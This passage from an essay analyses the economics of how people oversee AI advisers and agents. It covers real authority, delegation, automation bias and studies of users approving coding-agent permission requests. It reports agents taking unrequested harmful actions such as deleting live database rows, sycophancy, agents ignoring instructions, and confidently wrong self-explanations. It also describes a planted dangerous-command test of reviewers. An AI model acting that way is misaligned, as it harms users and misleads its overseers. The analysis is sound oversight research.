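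They find that an employer who can observe verification could shrink the range of workers whose quality falls by paying for it. Owners who buy verification for themselves may need little encouragement. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI capacity and how much verification to pay for, and finds that they do not necessarily buy too little verification. If the firms' AI systems create no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. If there is a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely. In either case, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification would raise welfare. Too little checking is therefore a more likely problem when the person who checks is not the one who suffers from the errors.

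### Advice that replaces an investigation

Even a person who works for herself can make worse decisions after receiving good advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies someone who gets accurate advice from an AI system, chooses how much further to investigate, and then acts. It separates the quality of her final decision from her net benefit, which is that quality minus the resources she used to investigate.

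In the paper's main example, a doctor's patient has a 10% chance of being in a severe state, a 30% chance of being at low risk, and a 60% chance of being in a state where treatment is harmful. Treatment is worth 3 in the severe state, 1 in the low-risk state, and −3 in the state where it is harmful. Not treating is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor runs some tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average. After subtracting 0.244 for the tests, the net benefit is 0.120.

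Now an AI system tells her, always correctly, whether the patient is severe, and she responds optimally. If the patient is severe, she treats. If not, the chance that treatment would be harmful is two in three, and the remaining uncertainty no longer justifies a test, so she doesn't treat. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, 17.6% less than before, because she no longer finds the low-risk patients who would have gained from treatment. But she spends nothing on tests, so her net benefit has more than doubled.

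Advice can also redirect attention. In a second example, a triage nurse sorts patients into three urgent categories and one routine one. Without advice, she concentrates on telling the urgent categories apart. Advice that makes the routine category seem more likely draws some of her attention to it, and the value of her decisions falls by about 0.6%. The loss is small, and Chen and colleagues use the example mainly to prove that the effect exists.

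They also prove that if there are only two possible states of the world, such as a good recommendation and a bad one, AI advice can never lower the average quality of decisions under a broad family of information costs. But that family assumes the official can get any kind of information in any amount, and she has only a one-hour check. In the earlier example of 1,000 files and a 98% adviser, she checked everything and four bad recommendations got through. Suppose the adviser adds an honest confidence rating, which separates the files into 900 that are 99% likely to be good and 100 that are 89% likely. She now checks only the 100. Nine bad recommendations get through among the files she skips, and about two among those she checks. She saves 900 hours and lets through about seven more mistakes, which are worth 720 hours, so the rating is useful to her even though nearly three times as many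 bad recommendations take effect.

Better advice does not reliably fix this. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some harmful advice is possible, advice can become steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions worse before it makes them better. Decisions get worse while the advice is good enough that she stops investigating, but not yet good enough to replace what she would have found. They recommend that anyone evaluating an AI adviser record how many tests, searches and file reviews people still carry out, as well as their final decisions.

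### Why framing gets less checking than answers

People usually check advice within the adviser's framing. With the bridge, the official had two costs to compare and knew when she had finished. To question the framing, she would have had to think of the ferry. The theory of rational inattention doesn't cover this problem, because Matějka and McKay assume that the person choosing knows every option and is unsure only about what each is worth. Caplin and colleagues show that even then, such a person will often not consider some of the options at all.

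The list of options also affects whether she checks anything. Matějka and McKay prove that adding an option can lead a person to investigate when they would otherwise have chosen without checking. Suppose that repairing the bridge is worth 0.5 either way, while replacing it is worth 1 if traffic holds up and 0 if traffic falls. The official thinks there is a 10% chance that traffic will hold up. With λ = 1, she approves the repair without reading the traffic forecast. If the list also includes a ferry worth 10 if traffic falls and −10 if it holds up, the forecast becomes worth reading. She usually chooses the ferry, but about one time in ten she learns that traffic will hold up and replaces the bridge, which she would never have done with the shorter list. An adviser that leaves out the ferry therefore also removes her reason to read the forecast.

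The threshold rule shows why she might not look for the ferry herself. Suppose she would need ten hours to work out her own account of the problem, and would find a better option, if one existed, one time in five. Then c/d is 50 hours, compared with 1.25 hours for checking an answer. She could reasonably accept an expected loss from bad framing 40 times as large as from a bad answer.

She would also be guessing at the probability that the framing is bad. She can estimate how often the adviser's answers are right, because someone can study a sample of them or wait for the results, but there is no such record for the options it left out. If the new bridge opens on time and stands for fifty years, nobody will learn what the ferry would have cost. The adviser may also be her only source for the numbers she uses to decide whether to check. If its summary implies that an error would waste 20 hours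 when it would really waste 60, the file falls below her 25-hour threshold and she doesn't check it.

One remedy is to make the adviser state its assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed what a task required and what an AI agent operating a computer had assumed. People using it on question-answering tasks found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In terms of the rule, the interface lowered c but barely changed d. Stated assumptions are easier to inspect, but a list of them won't include whatever the system failed to consider.

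Checking the framing takes less time per decision when many decisions share it. If the same criteria govern 200 permits a week, ten hours spent questioning them comes to three minutes a permit in the first week alone, and one bad criterion could cause many of the errors. For decisions like these, checking the framing may be the best use of the official's time. The bridge is a harder case because she will decide on it only once, and checking its framing won't help her with any other decision.

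## Who really decides when a principal approves what she has not examined?

In the model by Aghion and Tirole, a principal chooses how much to check, and that choice determines what share of decisions passes to her adviser. By this account, the adviser decides the 180 recommendations the official doesn't read, even though she chose to rely on the adviser for them.

### How the model works

A principal hires an adviser to look for a project, as a board relies on its managers or a chief executive on a division head. There are at least three possible projects, and at first they all look alike. The project that is best for the principal would bring her a profit of B, and the one that is best for the adviser would bring it a private benefit of b, such as useful experience or easier work. If the adviser's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α is the degree of congruence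 and lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, each party gains from just one of them, and α is the probability that both gain from the same one.

By making an effort, the adviser learns what every project is worth with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. The principal can investigate too. She learns everything with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises more and more steeply. The adviser then makes a recommendation, and she chooses. Her expected payoff is

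EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers the cases where she has found out for herself which project is best and picks it. The second covers the cases where she knows nothing, the adviser knows everything, and she takes its recommendation. The third is the burden of her own investigation.

When the principal has learned nothing about the projects, picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing, because at least one would do serious harm and she can't tell which. Doing nothing brings her zero, while the adviser's recommendation brings her αB on average, so she approves it. She could still say no, but she has no reason to, so the adviser gets its favourite project. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority but the adviser has real authority.

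This step assumes, as a footnote states, that a project that suits only the adviser leaves the principal no worse off than no project at all. If such a project would harm her, she should approve unread only if a bad approval does less than α/(1 − α) times as much harm as a good one does good, where α is the probability that the adviser's choice is right for her. The official's limit of 19 times would fall to 1.5 times if the adviser were right for her only 60% of the time. She may still have some power if the adviser can prove what a project would do, because she can refuse to sign until it has ruled out the harmful ones. Without such proof, she has to rely on the odds that the project is good for her.

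She investigates up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it is worth:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

She gets αeB by relying on the adviser, so she gains (1 − αe)B by knowing the answer herself. She checks more when more is at stake, and less when the adviser is better informed or more congruent.

### The same overruling rate from very different advisers

Suppose the adviser always knows what each project is worth, so e = 1. Let B = 1 and the cost of investigating be E²/2. (This simplifies the paper's cost function, which rises so steeply near certainty that neither party is ever sure to be informed.) The condition then becomes E = 1 − α.

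At α = 0.9, the principal examines 10% of recommendations. A tenth of those don't suit her, so she overrules 1% of all recommendations. She approves the 90% she doesn't examine, including 9% that she would have overruled had she looked. At α = 0.6, she examines 40%, overrules 16%, and approves unexamined 24% that she would have overruled.

The share that gets past her is α(1 − α), which is largest when α is one half, so the adviser that gets the most past her is one she has moderate reason to trust. An adviser with α = 0.3 gets 21% past her, compared with 24% for the one with α = 0.6, because she examines 70% of what it recommends.

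An inspector who knows that the principal overrules only 1% of recommendations cannot tell how many of them serve her. With the first adviser, 90% do. Suppose the adviser with α = 0.6 works on something that takes 16 times as much effort to investigate. The principal then informs herself on only 2.5% of decisions. She again overrules 1% of recommendations, but she approves 39% that she would have overruled if she had informed herself. This adviser works against her four times as often as the first, even though she approves the same share of recommendations from both.

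The inspector could tell the two advisers apart by dividing the number of recommendations she overruled by the number she examined. This gives 10% for the first adviser and 40% for the second. The method works only if the office records what she examined as well as what she decided, and if the files she examined are typical of the rest.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates censor themselves. An adviser may not propose its favourite project if it knows the project won't go through. A low overruling rate could therefore mean that the principal has great influence or very little. They also suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation court, since people seek out whoever can give them what they want.

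### Choosing an adviser and choosing an outcome

In this model, the principal controls how often she examines recommendations, and she would examine more of them if she cared more about the outcome. But when she approves one unexamined, she leaves the choice of project to the adviser. The result would have been different if the adviser had wanted another project, but not if she had.

A superior may look into a project, know that it isn't the one she would have picked, and let it go ahead because she wants a reputation for not meddling. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping. She has given way on a matter she understands, and she would have stepped in if it had been important enough.

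*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a test for human approval in research that people do with AI systems. Approval is substantive only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Otherwise it may become ceremonial, and the person may take the blame for results she couldn't meaningfully control. The official passes this test on any single file, since she could always open it, but she fails it on the 200 files together, and the public holds her responsible for all of them.

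Some lawyers have tried to make responsibility follow real authority. Aghion and Tirole describe a view, gaining ground in American liability law when they wrote, that directors, parent companies and creditors should bear more liability for harm if they oversee fewer activities or subsidiaries. One person can know what happens in two factories but not in two hundred. On this view, the official would bear less blame for each bad permit as her workload grew, which would leave the public with nobody to hold to account. Aghion and Tirole also see a danger in heavy liability, which may lead companies to break themselves up to escape it.

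### Why a superior might want to be overloaded

So far, checking less has only let more bad decisions through. With a human adviser, it also has a benefit. The adviser has to work to learn anything, and it chooses its effort so that

(1 − E)b = h′(e),

where h is the cost of that effort. Whenever the principal informs herself, she picks her own favourite and the adviser's work makes no difference. The more often she does so, the less reason the adviser has to find anything out.

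Suppose that α = 0.9, B = 1 and b = 0.5, and that effort reduces the adviser's payoff by e²/2 and the principal's by E². If each makes the best response to the other's effort, the principal informs herself 35% of the time, the adviser learns something 32% of the time, and her payoff is about 0.416. If she could commit to informing herself only 9% of the time, the adviser would learn something 45% of the time, and her payoff would rise to about 0.455. But the adviser wouldn't believe a promise to do this, because once it was working that hard, her best choice would be to inform herself 30% of the time.

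Aghion and Tirole argue that a heavy workload makes a superior's promise not to interfere believable. In Section V of their paper, a superior has several subordinates, and her cost depends on the total attention she gives them. They call a firm overloaded if adding one more subordinate would lower its profit when everyone's behaviour stays the same. They show that a firm at its best size is always overloaded. The last subordinate hired takes up more attention than he is worth, but the others make up for it by working harder because their superior has less time to interfere.

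In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole observe that committing herself to playing golf would serve the boss even better than having too much work. But her subordinates can rely on her being overworked and not on her staying on the course, since she would leave whenever checking their work was worth more to her than the game.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best number of subordinates is higher than it would seem if one ignored the effect on effort, but a firm can still take on too many. They mention the common complaint that the conglomerates of the 1960s put their headquarters in charge of more units than anyone there could understand.

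Sharing the supervision doesn't necessarily restore control either. In the example with a fully informed adviser and α = 0.6, suppose two equal partners replace the single principal. Each receives half the profit and hopes the other will investigate. Each then informs herself on about 17% of decisions, and the chance that at least one of them knows the answer is 31%, compared with 40% for the principal alone. If the effort needed to investigate more decisions rose much more steeply, two partners could be better informed than one.

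Urgency also gives the adviser more real authority. Suppose a project earns money every week until it becomes obsolete, but earns nothing while the principal investigates, which she can do only after the adviser proposes it. Each week of delay costs her α times a week's best profit. In return, she has about a 10% chance of finding the answer and gaining an extra 1 − α of that best profit in every remaining week. At α = 0.9, investigating is worthwhile only if the project will last more than about 90 weeks. At α = 0.6, the threshold is 15 weeks. Aghion and Tirole add that an adviser whose project doesn't suit the principal might hold it back until there is little time left to examine it. A late proposal could therefore be a warning sign, and might deserve more attention than its deadline seems to allow.

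Reputation can have some of the same effects as overload. A patient superior who deals with many subordinates can become known for overruling them only when a project would lose money. They then work harder, and she accepts some projects she knows are second best. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, hold that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority sits only at the top. If so, a subordinate's freedom to decide may depend on the boss having a reason to keep her word.

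### An adviser that needs no encouragement

Probably none of this applies to an AI adviser. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI systems have no significant effort costs once built. An AI adviser keeps reading the files even if it expects the official to overrule it. If its effort e stays at 1 however much she checks, she gains only time by leaving decisions unexamined.

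An AI adviser may lack initiative for other reasons. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that a system may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or because its training has biased it towards following instructions. The official couldn't fix this by checking less, because it comes from how the vendor trained the system.

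The overload result also fails for such an adviser, because it depends on subordinates working harder when their boss is busy. But the official's control over each adviser still weakens as she adds more. Suppose she supervises several AI advisers, each with α = 0.9 and e = 1, and her cost is half the square of her total checking. She then does the same total amount of checking however many advisers she has, so she informs herself on 10% of decisions with one adviser and on 0.1% of each adviser's decisions with a hundred. Each added adviser still brings her 0.9 minus its running cost, because she can approve all its recommendations without examining any. She should therefore keep adding advisers as long as there is work for them and each costs less than 0.9 to run.

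*Intelligent AI Delegation* calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. In this example, the principal would have good reason to exceed that number even if she knew it. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* models how work is divided between machine prediction and human judgement, and concludes that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them.

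When the adviser is a machine, the problem of initiative moves to the people who work alongside it. Athey and colleagues change Aghion and Tirole's model so that an AI system does the investigating for the principal. It finds her best project with probability E at no further cost, while a human employee, whose aims differ somewhat from hers, has to make an effort to learn anything. The better the AI is, the less effort the employee makes, even if the employee has the final say. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

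The loss can be large. In their example with simple cost functions and α = 0.9, the principal gets 0.9 without the AI. If the AI has the final say whenever it finds an answer, she gets about 0.72 with an AI that finds it 44% of the time, and the AI has to find it 89% of the time before she gets 0.9 again. If the employee has the final say instead, the threshold is 90%. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or one biased towards results that the employee dislikes, so that the employee stays alert. These results come from a short theoretical model, and the example assumes that employees respond strongly to incentives. If they respond less, a better AI is always worth having.

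Congruence is harder to change when the adviser is a bought system. Aghion and Tirole treat congruence (α) as fixed, but mention that a principal could raise it by choosing and training her staff, designing their careers, or restricting what they may do. A company that can't retrain the system it buys, an arrangement Park calls "stacked delegation", has lost part of this power. It can still write better instructions, but it may not be able to find out what α is.

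### Keeping the decision or giving it away

The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can find the answer herself if she tries hard enough. In practice, a principal often can't, and can only listen to someone who knows it.

Suppose the official has to set the size of a grant. The right amount is between nothing and £1 million, every amount is equally likely, and only the adviser knows which is right. The official's loss is the square of her error, with the error measured in millions of pounds. She knows that the adviser always wants to give £100,000 more than the right amount. Economists call this difference the adviser's bias, which here is 0.1.

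She can't take the adviser's figures at face value, because it would then add £100,000 to each of them. If she subtracted £100,000, it would add £200,000, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium such an adviser reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof of that paper's first theorem and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. With a bias of £100,000 there can be at most two intervals, and the border between them is at £300,000. The official grants £150,000 if the adviser reports the lower interval and £650,000 if it reports the upper one. When the right amount is exactly £300,000, the adviser would like to give £400,000, which is equally far from both grants. Below the border it prefers the smaller grant and above it the larger, so it has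 nothing to gain by misreporting.

If she ignores the adviser and always grants £500,000, her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she listens, it is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. If she hands over the decision, the adviser gives £100,000 too much every time, and her loss is 0.1², or 0.010. The same calculation for other biases gives the following losses.

| Adviser's bias | She ignores it | She listens and decides | She hands over the decision |
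|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), the economist Wouter Dessein showed that a principal does better to delegate than to listen and decide, unless her aims and the adviser's differ greatly relative to her own uncertainty. A small bias distorts the adviser's decisions only a little, but it makes the adviser's reports much vaguer, because the principal is always on guard against exaggeration. Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser that expects a veto has reason to shape its proposals to survive one, so they reveal less of what it knows. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on human sign-off to keep an AI adviser in check,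 though a principal could also limit what the adviser may choose.

The official who signs grants unread falls between these cases. If she had time to think about each figure, she would subtract £100,000, the adviser would start to inflate its requests, and they would end up with two crude categories. Because she has no time, and the adviser knows it, it can ask for what it wants. As in the golf example, being too busy to adjust the figures commits her in a way a promise could not, so she gets the 0.010 that comes with delegation even though she has not delegated the decision.

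How often the principal overrules the adviser is uninformative here too. In the case where she listens and then decides, the adviser could simply recommend one of the two grants, and she would accept every recommendation. Her approval rate would be 100% whatever the adviser wants, whether its bias is 0.01 or 0.2.

The case for handing over the decision weakens if the official doesn't know the adviser's bias. Suppose she thinks there is a four in five chance that it is 0.1 and a one in five chance that it is 0.65. Her expected loss from handing over the decision is then about 0.093, which is more than she would lose by ignoring the adviser. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) review further exceptions in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*. If the conflict depends on facts that only the adviser knows, its reports may become more informative, and either arrangement can be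 better. Listening can also be better if the principal has information of her own, or if the adviser knows only part of the picture.

They also ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager had to choose one of three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid her 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the manager 10 and the worker 120, and a compromise paid each 80. The manager could either decide after hearing a message from the worker or delegate the choice to the worker, with restrictions if she wished.

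Managers often kept the decision, and were not clearly more likely to delegate when interests were more closely aligned. When they did delegate, they imposed tighter restrictions if conflict was more likely. Workers' messages were more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts, which may partly explain why keeping the decision is so common in practice. Workers almost always told the truth when they and the manager wanted the same thing, but distorted it when they did not. A manager who judged a worker only by the three situations where their interests matched would have found almost nothing to complain about.

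## Do people defer to AI for good reasons or from bias?

The models so far mostly describe people who choose well how much to check, but real people may not. If people ration their attention sensibly, they will check more when more is at stake, when they gain more from being right, when they have reason to doubt the adviser, and when checking is quicker. If they defer from automation bias instead, they will leave output unchecked even where a check would clearly have been worth the time.

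It is hard to tell rational deference from bias in practice, because a biased person can also check the AI's work more when the stakes are higher. Suppose two officials should each check every file on which an error would waste more than 25 hours. One does, but the other checks only files on which an error would waste more than 100. Both check more as the stakes rise, and they behave differently only on files between the two thresholds. An observer who doesn't know the right threshold can't tell which official is using the wrong one.

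Long before anyone used language models, the engineering psychologist Neville Moray made a similar point about people who monitor automated equipment. Other researchers had called operators complacent for missing faults. Moray argued that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency, since even an ideal monitor has to look away from one instrument to look at another. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look at an instrument and show that the operator looked less often.

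People's beliefs about their own checking are also evidence of whether they defer for good reasons. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result than if she had checked it well. If she feels just as sure either way, she is probably misjudging the value of checking.

### Recruiters and radiologists

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua wrote up in 2022. He gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. Some worked alone, and the others had an AI system that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time and knew which system they had. Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and did better than those with the 85% system, who worked faster and delegated more.

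Rational inattention predicts that people will make less effort with a better system. The worse results don't prove bias either. In the model by Huang and colleagues, even an unbiased worker can gain from a better AI while her employer's results suffer. The recruiters with the 85% system could presumably have done at least as well as the others if they had worked as hard, but we can't say they should have without knowing what a good hire was worth to them.

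In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, professional radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the AI's findings as independent of their own, although the two overlapped. As a result, the AI's help did not reliably improve their diagnoses.

In both experiments, the system made a prediction and a person made the decision. More recent studies look at agents, which carry out a task in many steps and may ask for approval along the way.

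### When users approve 97% of requests

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic published the figures in August 2026 to explain why its automated reviewer would replace most of the requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

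Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, but takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. The rate alone is not enough evidence for this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% deserved approval.

The rejected plans are more informative, because people who accepted whatever the machine produced would not reject two plans in five. A plan governs many later commands, so a minute spent reading it does more good than a minute spent reading one command. The user also knows better than the agent what she wants it to build. But Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, and plans presumably come up less often. Habit could also explain why people reject plans more often than commands. The plans may also have deserved rejection more often.

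The 97% figure combines users who would lose little from a mistake with users who would lose a lot, so it would help to know whether people read more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose that reading a command takes five seconds and catches nine in ten harmful commands, and that one command in 10,000 is harmful. Reading every command then saves time only if a harmful one would waste more than about 15 hours. Someone working in a folder that she could easily recreate should approve commands without reading them, but someone whose agent can reach her company's customer database should probably read every line.

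Anthropic has some evidence about users with something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. Some of the manual users probably approved actions they would have wanted to stop. But Anthropic did not assign users to either mode, and it used an AI model to grade the harm. The figures also don't show how many harmless requests a user would have had to read to stop one harmful action.

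Many users have chosen not to receive some permission requests. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users decided in advance what not to check, which looks more like a choice about where to direct their attention than a lapse. Some may still have accepted more risk than they meant to because they didn't realise how much their rules allow. A rule that lets any Python program run sounds narrow, but a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

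### The planted command

Anthropic also ran a controlled study, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

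The testers had little reason to check the commands, even though reading one takes seconds and most were recognisably dangerous (the automated reviewer blocked 89% of them). They were not working on their own code, and an error would have done them little or no harm. When the possible loss is that small, even a five-second check isn't worth making. Some testers may have read the command and approved it because they assumed, correctly, that approving it in a test environment wouldn't run anything dangerous. The study is therefore weak evidence of how carefully developers protect their own employers' data.

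The fall from 17% to 5% could be due to fatigue, as answering one request after another can turn approval into a habit. But 50 safe requests are also evidence that the next one will be safe. How much they should change a tester's mind depends on what she believed at the start. If she first guessed that one request in ten was dangerous, and gave that guess as much weight as ten observed requests, 50 safe ones would lower her estimate to one in 60. If she started with an estimate of one in 1,000, based on a thousand earlier requests, the same 50 would lower it only to one in 1,050.

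Learning could therefore explain a steep fall among newcomers, but not among people who have used such agents for months. Even for newcomers, the 50 requests are good evidence only if they read the requests or would have noticed any harm. A break in the middle of the session would help separate learning from fatigue, because rest relieves fatigue without changing the evidence, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

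The fall might also be partly due to differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so different people saw it early and late in the session. If the testers who reached 50 requests tended to click fastest, they might have caught fewer dangerous commands at any point in the session. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position.

In its announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on. This advice follows from rational inattention. The test could not show whether people follow it, because none of the testers faced high stakes.

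### What users do as they gain experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published an earlier study of how people use the same agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

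Interruptions did not fall as automatic approval rose, which suggests that blind trust doesn't fully explain the rise. Experienced users seem to have shifted their attention from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble. That would be sensible for people who have learned where the agent tends to go wrong.

Part of the change may have other causes. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's account, notes that by default the agent asks for approval of every action. Some users may have taken a while to set the product up as they preferred. Interruptions could also rise because users who switch to automatic approval can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. And people who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

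Anthropic thinks users allow agents less freedom than the agents could handle. If so, people check too much, just as the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. But Anthropic sells the agent and gains if people use it more freely. Part of the company's evidence is how difficult the tasks are that agents sometimes complete, which doesn't show how much damage they would do unsupervised.

### How developers explain their checking

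Approval rates don't show what people were thinking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Nearly all used coding agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers' accounts fit rational inattention quite well. One developer reads and approves every line of serious software, because her colleagues make decisions that rely on her knowing exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" when building a prototype for a demonstration. Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they agreed on a plan with it beforehand and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately, so that later checks took less effort.

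When the developers reviewed finished work, they relied on four rules of thumb. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, and that a quick look would reveal any problems. They also thought it reasonable to trust the agent in areas they knew little about. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these rules to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and abilities settle for a choice that is good enough. They regard the rules as necessary adaptations, not laziness.

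Whether such a rule is sensible depends on how often it fails, which interviews can't measure. Two other developers in the study gave some reason to doubt the first rule. One said that agents sometimes ignore instructions and go off on a tangent. The other said that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, but always stated confidently. Relying on tests seems safer, but several developers pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests.

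Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in the fourth rule. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and the code looked fine. Hardwig would recommend deferring in a field one doesn't know, because a layperson's own check finds so little. By the same reasoning, the developer's review should not have reassured him much. He would have done better to find someone who knew Go, or to accept that he was taking the agent's word for it.

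Interviews are also limited because people can explain why they decided to skip a check but may not mention checks that never occurred to them.

### When oversight lapses unnoticed

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked about such lapses directly, starting with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. The users also said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and after the system had done well. One said he knew he was doing it, and that the problem was discipline, not awareness. But another said that when she was really busy, she might not realise she had stopped thinking about the output. A third noticed only when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

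Rational inattention can't directly explain a lapse that a person doesn't notice, because she didn't decide on it. But the lapse may follow from an earlier, reasonable decision. One user described checking a system's work at first, concluding that it was doing a good job, and then becoming "mindless". The system's good record was a reason to check it less, but not to stop checking whether it still worked well.

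Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed a set of automatic checks. In the other two the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

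Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed this, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

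Many of these people were therefore willing to check but checked the wrong thing. Those who resolved the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. The extra five minutes may not have seemed worthwhile in a laboratory exercise, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

However, that doesn't explain why people were so confident. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect got through, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. This may not be evidence of bias, for a reason like Moray's. The researchers had planted the defects, and someone who justifiably trusts an agent that is nearly always right will also be confident on the rare occasions it is wrong.

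But after the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone their results, and most had missed the silent defect in that round. In the second round, participants still missed 17 of 35 silent defects, yet their average confidence on these tasks had fallen only from 4.17 to 4.09. Someone who weighed the evidence properly should have become noticeably less sure. This is better evidence of bias than the approval rates, though the bias seems to involve people's trust in their own checks as much as their trust in the AI.

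Their behaviour changed even though their confidence didn't. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better and understood the results better. Seeing that the agent could be wrong may have made them more careful, as rational inattention predicts, though they had also had more practice.

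Any extra care after a visible failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Someone who starts by treating every error rate for the agent as equally likely should put the chance of another failure at two in three after one failure, and at one in two after a success follows it. This would justify checking somewhat less, but not almost giving up. Still, the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure.

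### Paying people to be right

A direct test would pay people for accuracy and see whether they check the AI's answers more. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and one of the experiments included this test. Participants answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions that made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random.

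Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on about half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Rational inattention predicts that people will check more when they have more to gain and when they learn that their adviser makes mistakes. Shaw and Nave introduced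 the pay and the feedback together, so their results can't show which caused the improvement.

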